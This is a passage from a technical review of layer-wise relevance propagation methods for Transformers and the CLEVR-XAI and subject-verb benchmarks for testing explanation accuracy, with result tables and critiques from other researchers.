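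The weights have a total relevance of 0.5. The softmax passes on about 0.41 of this, since 1.099 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 0.41, and the remaining 0.09 goes to the hidden bias. Each score is a sum of products of query and key components, so the relevance is again split equally, with about 0.21 each for the query and the key.

The division of relevance between the scores is somewhat arbitrary. Adding 1 to both scores changes neither the weights nor the output, but it changes the scores' relevances to about 0.79 and −0.38. Their sum is still 0.41.

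The softmax rule may explain why the equal split succeeds in Transformers after performing close to random deletion in Arras's tests on LSTMs. In those tests, relevance that entered a gate passed through the sigmoid undiminished, whereas in AttnLRP, a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token passes almost no relevance to the attention scores. The values then receive relevance in the same pattern as if the attention weights were treated as constants, but half as much.

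Achtibat and colleagues replaced the constant-weight rules with their own in one type of layer after another. For LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters), the scores below are the area between the perturbation curves for removing the least relevant tokens first and for removing the most relevant first. For Mixtral and Flan-T5, they are the share of questions for which the most relevant token was inside the answer in the given passage. Higher scores are better for all three models.

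| Layers with AttnLRP rules | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gated feed-forward | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| All of these and routing | – | – | 0.96 | – |

Only about half of the improvement on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral comes from attention. Another part comes from the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In these two models, the feed-forward layers multiply two branches after applying a function called SiLU to one of them. Ali and colleagues had not discussed such layers, so the comparison extends their approach by holding the SiLU branch constant. That branch is a poor match for an LSTM gate because SiLU has no upper limit and grows with its input. The branch can carry content as well as control, so a rule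 that gives it no relevance is harder to justify. Mixtral also has a routing layer that chooses which feed-forward blocks process each token, and the constant-weight approach leaves out this choice too.

The advantage is much smaller in image models. When both methods used a noise-reducing rule in the linear layers, AttnLRP scored 6.19 on an image Transformer and the constant-weight version scored 6.06. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax for such models when speed matters.

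They also used the relevance of internal units to change a model's output. Given a prompt about where the ice bear lives, the small language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a unit that responds to text about cold. When they switched this unit off and strongly amplified another that responds to sweets, the model continued with a candy store. This shows that AttnLRP can find units that affect the output, though a few chosen prompts cannot show how reliably it finds them.

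### Both methods as a modified Gradient×Input

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) connect this work to the earlier rules for gates. They state that treating attention weights as constant is equivalent to signal-take-all, and that AttnLRP's equal split is similar to a rule from *RUDDER* and the 2019 chapter. They also show how to compute both methods with ordinary gradients.

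The idea is to rewrite a layer so that its output stays the same but the software treats part of the calculation as constant when it computes the gradient. Gradient×Input on the rewritten network then gives the LRP relevances. With square brackets around the constant part, the two rules for a product $z=pv$ are

$$\text{signal-take-all: } \hat z=[p]\,v,\qquad \text{equal-split: } \hat z=\tfrac12\,pv+\bigl[\tfrac12\,pv\bigr].$$

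The proof for the equal split takes one line. Only the first half of $\hat z$ contributes to the gradient, so

$$R_p=p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial p}=p\cdot\tfrac12 v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\hat z}=\tfrac12\,\hat z\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\hat z}=\tfrac12 R_z ,$$

and the same holds for $v$. The factor of one half cancels the doubling that plain Gradient×Input causes at every product.

Some other layers need similar changes. For an activation function, the software holds the ratio of output to input constant, so that all the relevance passes through. For LayerNorm, it holds the divisor constant. The softmax needs no change because AttnLRP's rule for it is already Gradient×Input. Weighted sums need no change either, and the calculation no longer divides by their outputs, so it doesn't need the epsilon rule's stabiliser.

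Ali and colleagues had already used this trick for attention and LayerNorm in 2022, though with plain gradients in the activation functions of the feed-forward blocks. Arras and colleagues credit Eberle and others (2023) with the first LRP implementation for a complete Transformer. Their own contributions are a full set of proofs, the extension to AttnLRP and a small software package, LRPx.

They compared LRPx with LXT, the package released with AttnLRP, which replaces the backward calculation in every layer. Over 1,000 sentences on two types of graphics processor, LRPx was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT, an older language model, and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. The gain is useful but modest, and it doesn't show which product rule is better. The paper's subject-verb benchmark doesn't either, since AttnLRP did better than constant weights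 on BERT and Llama but mostly worse on GPT-2.

### Objections and later uses

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues against the equal split. Its first objection is that the relevance each factor receives depends on how the product is grouped. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first, so the same function gets two different explanations.

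They confirmed the effect on two versions of a small image classifier that had the same weights but a different order of multiplication. AttnLRP's relevances for the two versions correlated at only 0.79. However, these networks had no softmax. A standard Transformer applies a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping. Signal-take-all would produce the same relevances for both groupings, as long as the same factor counts as the signal in each.

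Their second objection concerns leave-one-out, a form of occlusion that removes one token at a time. On BERT and short film-review sentences, relevances with constant weights correlated with leave-one-out at 0.52, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. Constant weights helped mainly in the middle and later layers. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

Leave-one-out is a questionable standard for long texts. In the perturbation test that You and colleagues also ran on IMDB, it scored 3.14, while AttnLRP scored 6.36 and constant weights 6.75. A long review usually contains several words that express the same sentiment, so removing any one of them changes little. On the short sentences, AttnLRP scored slightly higher than constant weights in this test, 0.83 to 0.79. Overall, the results somewhat support the signal-take-all side, at least for BERT. You and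 colleagues credit constant weights to Ali and colleagues and cite no paper led by Arras.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, accept the equal split but argue that LRP neglects the position of words. Attention by itself ignores word order, so a Transformer needs separate information about positions. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Many newer ones, including the Llama family, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish and colleagues send part of the relevance to the position vectors or the rotations and add it to the token's total. For rotations, this works only if relevance reaches the queries and keys, which it would not do if the attention weights were treated as constants. The paper cites Arras's 2017 and 2019 work on recurrent networks only as background.

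On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3, their method raised the area under the activation curve from .365 to .377, and relevance from positions alone reached .374. For next-word prediction, their method raised the area only from .559 to .562.

Part of the gain seems to come from collecting the relevance separately in each layer and keeping only the positive part. Without this step, the activation score on IMDB with LLaMA 2 fell from .796 to .759, below AttnLRP's .779. Dropping the negative part also means the final relevances no longer add up to the output. There is fairly good evidence that positions matter, but weaker evidence for this way of counting them.

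Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP, and therefore the equal split, to study mistakes by the open language models Qwen3 and Olmo 3. They looked for the first token at which an answer went wrong and an alternative token that would have corrected it, then explained the difference between the two tokens' scores. The tasks covered following instructions, mathematics, programming and acting as an agent. Inputs for the agent tasks averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

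A single backward pass gives the relevance of each internal state but does not show how much relevance flows from one state to another. To trace these flows through long inputs, Tan and colleagues process many states in one batch. Their implementation extends the 2025 gradient-based method of Arras and her co-authors, while the product rule comes from Achtibat and colleagues. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies AttnLRP to forecasting models, also uses a modified Gradient×Input but credits that form to Achtibat and colleagues.

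Tan and colleagues found the explanations informative for some mistakes but not all. This form of the method compares a clear wrong token with a replacement that leads to a correct answer, and only 17 to 41 per cent of the failures they collected, depending on the task, had such a pair.

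## Testing explanations against known answers

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) extended tests with known answers from the arithmetic tasks of 2019 to images. Arras and Ahmed Osman contributed equally. The paper expanded a smaller version from March 2020, *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* by Osman and colleagues, and was published in *Information Fusion* in 2022.

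They had two main objections to the tests then in use. A perturbation test gives the network images with altered pixels, unlike any in its training data, so the output may change because the image is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Related tests randomise the network's weights or retrain it on altered images, so they examine a different network from the one that needs explaining.

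The other objection is to localisation tests, which check whether the relevance falls on the labelled object. These tests rely on the network ignoring the background, and trained classifiers often don't. Some fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and some label an empty hilly landscape a "herd of sheep". An explanation that correctly highlighted the hills would fail the test, while a method that always points to the centre of the photograph does well because the object is usually there.

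### Scenes, questions and masks

Arras and her co-authors responded by using images whose background contains no information. CLEVR is an existing dataset that tests whether a network can answer questions about computer-generated scenes. They used its generator to make 10,000 new scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. The objects differ in shape, size, colour and material, and they often stand close together or partly hide one another.

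Questions also make the test more selective. An ordinary image classifier detects much the same features whatever class one asks about, so its heatmaps for different classes look alike. In this test, the question changes the processing inside the network, so a good heatmap should move from one object to another when the question changes.

Each of the 39,761 simple questions is about one object, for example "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The generator stores every question as a short program, which in this case finds the sphere and looks up its material. The researchers rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and every object in its own flat colour. This second image shows exactly which pixels belong to the sphere, and those pixels form the ground truth mask.

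The other 100,000 questions involve counting, comparison and spatial relations, and their programs have up to 24 steps. It is debatable which objects matter for a question like "Is there any other thing that has the same size as the shiny sphere?", so Arras and colleagues made several masks. The narrowest contains only the shiny sphere, which the program must identify uniquely. A wider one adds the other objects of that size, and a third adds everything the program selected at any step, such as the other shiny objects. A final mask covers all objects in the scene and is used to check whether relevance falls on the background.

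### Two measures of accuracy

A heatmap for a colour image has three values per pixel, one per colour channel, and the researchers first combine these into one number that cannot be negative. Relevance mass accuracy is then the fraction of the total relevance that falls inside the mask. For relevance rank accuracy, one takes the $K$ most relevant pixels, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask, and counts how many of them lie inside it. With $M$ for the mask and $T_K$ for the top $K$ pixels,

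$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{p\in M}R_p}{\sum_p R_p},\qquad \text{rank accuracy}=\frac{|T_K\cap M|}{K}.$$

Take a heatmap of nine pixels, with the three mask pixels in bold:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{6}&\mathbf{4}&1\\ \mathbf{2}&3&1\\ 1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The mask holds 12 of the total relevance of 20, so the mass accuracy is 0.60. The three highest values are 6, 4 and 3, and two of them are in the mask, so the rank accuracy is 0.67. If the 3 in the middle were 23, the mass accuracy would drop to 0.30 while the rank accuracy would stay the same. A few extreme pixels can therefore distort the mass accuracy while hardly affecting the rank accuracy.

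Mass accuracy does not require the relevance to match the object's whole surface. Arras and colleagues say the same of rank accuracy, but a perfect rank accuracy requires every pixel in the mask to outrank every pixel outside it. A network that recognises a sphere from part of its surface would therefore lose points on rank accuracy.

The scores also depend on how the channels are combined. The researchers tried ten ways and kept the best for each method. For mass accuracy, the best ones generally squared the relevances, which gives more weight to large values. Squaring the relevances in the example raises its mass accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80.

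### Results on a Relation Network

The test used a Relation Network, which encodes the image with convolutional layers and the question with an LSTM, then processes pairs of image positions together with the question. It answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions and 93.3 per cent of the complex ones correctly. The researchers evaluated only the relevance assigned to the image, so they did not test the rule for LSTM gates.

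Several of the ten methods are variations on the gradient. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance instead. Guided Backprop and Deconvnet change how the gradient passes through ReLU units. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and enlarges the result, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this by the output of Guided Backprop.

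The table gives average scores for correctly answered questions. The scores for complex questions exclude counting questions and use the narrowest mask. Excitation Backprop has its own row, although it is LRP with the alpha-beta rule ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$) in every layer.

| Method | Simple, mass | Simple, rank | Complex, mass | Simple, mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
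| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
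| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

LRP puts a clearly larger share of its relevance on the target object than the other methods do. Most of the rest falls on other objects, whereas Guided Backprop puts more than a quarter of its relevance on the empty background.

However, the result depends heavily on the LRP rule. The best version used the alpha-beta rule in the hidden layers and the rule for bounded pixel values in the first layer, as deep Taylor decomposition recommends. LRP did very poorly with the epsilon rule in every layer, although that rule had worked well on text. The poor result fits the rule's close relationship with Gradient×Input, which is also near the bottom of the table.

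The ranking conflicts with earlier studies. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM had failed tests that randomised the network's weights or its training labels, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM had passed. Another group removed the most relevant pixels, retrained the network and concluded that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop were no better than random guesses. Arras and colleagues suspect that both procedures are too far removed from the original network and its task.

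That seems a reasonable objection to retraining, but randomisation tests measure something different. They check whether an explanation depends on what the network learned, and a method could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Grad-CAM's very low scores may also be partly due to its coarse maps. Its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when the target objects were larger than 1,000 pixels.

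### Does the network look at the marked object?

The researchers assume in this benchmark that a network that answers correctly has used the object in the mask. To support this assumption, they restricted the test to correctly answered questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The scores of the three best methods changed by at most 0.02, and the researchers concluded that the network mainly uses the target whatever the question.

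The last step is somewhat circular, since it uses heatmaps to validate the masks that are meant to validate heatmaps. But the colour questions are good evidence on their own because their masks are hard to dispute. LRP still had the highest mass accuracy on them, at 0.87, compared with 0.70 for Integrated Gradients and 0.64 for Guided Backprop.

For other questions, the masks are less reliable. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the network could use an object's shadow to judge its shape, and the masks leave shadows out. Scores also depend on the network's confidence. LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when the network gave its answer a probability above 0.99999, perhaps because the network does use information from several objects when it is less confident. A score below 1 therefore does not necessarily mean that the explanation is wrong.

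Another weakness is that the masks depend on the question but not on the answer. An explanation gets a perfect score even if it highlights the same pixels of the right sphere for "metal" and for "rubber". Sixt and Landgraf found this fault in heatmaps from the z⁺-rule, which also produced LRP's best result, so LRP's results on CLEVR-XAI cannot refute their criticism.

The comparison also shows every method at its best, because the researchers chose each method's settings on the simple questions and reported results on those same questions. They wrote that an ideal method would have no free parameters to tune, since in practice there is no mask to tune against. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with an average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with the black image that its inventors used. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommended.

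LRP benefited from tuning too, and Samek, one of its inventors, said in BIFOLD's *Benchmarking neural network explanations* that the team was "extremely happy" to find it among the best methods. It is reassuring, then, that Excitation Backprop, which uses a single LRP rule in every layer, still beat the tuned versions of all the non-LRP methods on the target object. Anyone can check new heatmaps against the published masks, but as of May 2024 the CLEVR-XAI repository still listed the code for the original heatmaps as forthcoming.

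### Subjects and verbs

In text, grammar can supply the known answer. In "The paintings in the old museum are", the verb is plural because "paintings" is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. Poerner and colleagues used this kind of agreement in 2018 to test explanations of recurrent networks. In their 2025 paper on Transformers, Arras and colleagues (Leila Arras, Bruno Puri, Patrick Kahardipraja, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek) used it to build a public benchmark of real sentences.

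The test began with 29,985 Wikipedia sentences that other researchers had collected. Each has at least one noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in grammatical number. A grammar parser identified the subject of each sentence. Removing invalid or ambiguous cases left 28,786 sentences, and slightly fewer for each model because the models split words differently. BERT sees the whole sentence with the verb hidden, while GPT-2 and Llama see only the words before it. The explanation concerns the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb forms, and the subject is the ground truth.

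The new method in this test was ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits the score into contributions from the attention and feed-forward blocks of every layer. It then traces the attention contributions back to the input tokens, treating the attention weights as constants, as LRP did before AttnLRP. Unlike LRP, it does not trace the output of the feed-forward blocks further back. Arras and colleagues extended it to Llama but not to BERT, whose layers have a different order.

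They adapted relevance mass accuracy from images, defining it as the fraction of positive relevance that falls on the subject. They also used mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the rank of the subject's most relevant token, so a subject in third place scores 1/3. The table covers the smaller model of each family, and "LRP" means the version with constant attention weights.

| Method | BERT-base, MRR | GPT-2 small, MRR | Llama-3.2-1B, MRR | BERT-base, mass | GPT-2 small, mass | Llama-3.2-1B, mass |
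|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | .705 | .634 | .814 | .260 | .318 | .387 |
| LRP | .637 | .706 | .533 | .208 | .367 | .221 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | .808 | .623 | – | .342 | .288 |
| Gradient | .718 | .551 | .366 | .245 | .255 | .151 |
| Gradient×Input | .316 | .353 | .407 | .095 | .152 | .183 |
| Random | .149 | .360 | .326 | .040 | .151 | .127 |

No method was best on every model and measure. AttnLRP was well ahead on Llama. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit had the best MRR, but LRP had higher mass accuracy. On BERT-base, plain gradients narrowly beat AttnLRP in MRR, but not in mass accuracy. The same methods came first on the larger GPT-2 and Llama models, while on the larger BERT model AttnLRP came first on both measures.

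Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ so much. One possible cause is the gated feed-forward layers in Llama, where AttnLRP had already shown an advantage in 2024. But AttnLRP also does better than constant weights on BERT, which has no such layers, so they can explain only part of the difference.

The mass accuracies are far below those on CLEVR-XAI. Even in the best result on Llama, more than 60 per cent of the positive relevance falls outside the subject. Some of that may be justified, because a word such as "these" also shows that the subject is plural. The models chose the right verb form in 92 to 97 per cent of cases despite the intervening nouns, so they probably don't just match the verb to the nearest noun, but they may still use other clues. The masks for sentences are therefore weaker ground truth than the masks for colour questions.

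Labelling errors can affect scores more than the choice of explanation method. Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on a similar benchmark, but marked the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to another verb. They reported a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of about .60 on GPT-2 small. With the correct subjects marked, it was .81, a change twice as large as the gap between ALTI-Logit and LRP on that model.

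### Use and criticism by others

The metrics from CLEVR-XAI have been used more widely than its images. The PyPI page for Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, lists both metrics and credits them to Arras and colleagues. Samek and Lapuschkin co-wrote Quantus, so this adoption is not fully independent. More distant uses come from signal processing. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a Python package that generates time series with known relevant sections, includes both metrics. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses mass accuracy to check whether explanations find disturbances in electrical power signals.

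The subject-verb benchmark has had less visible influence. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) cite the paper in *DePass*, but they tested their method for Transformers by masking tokens and measuring the change in the answer's probability.

In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined rank accuracy and other measures on satellite images. They argue that localisation measures become unreliable when a class covers much of the image. If a forest fills the whole picture, every heatmap scores 1. The measures also don't account for classes that occur together, so relevance on the sea counts as an error even when the sea is real evidence for a ship. Finally, they require accurate masks, which for satellite images are expensive and sometimes out of date. CLEVR-XAI avoids most of these problems because its scenes are artificial, but they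 can arise when its metrics are used on real photographs.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used rank accuracy to compare 11 vision models on chest X-rays and photographs of pets, with five explanation methods that did not include LRP. Larger models did not reliably score higher, and many scores were low even where the classifiers were almost perfect. On the COVID-19 X-rays, Integrated Gradients scored between 0.20 and 0.24. A random heatmap would score about 0.18, because the masks marking the infection cover about 18% of the image on average. Scores this low could mean that the explanation is poor or that the network relies on something outside the marked infection, and on real X-rays rank accuracy cannot distinguish between the two.

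Cedro and Chlebus also criticise Arras and colleagues for squaring relevances when combining the colour channels, because this turns evidence against a class into evidence for it. Their alternative metric averages the fraction of positive relevance inside the mask and the fraction of negative relevance outside it. The criticism is fair, but for the gradient-based methods with signed relevances, the new metric stayed near 0.5, the value for random relevance, and Cedro and Chlebus concede that it barely distinguishes between models.

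The subject-verb benchmark suggests a reason. Another of its measures is based on the assumption that the subject should receive positive relevance and every other token zero or negative relevance. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP scored .382 on this measure, below the .501 of random relevance. Arras and colleagues concluded that the assumption was wrong, since inputs outside the mask need not count against the prediction.
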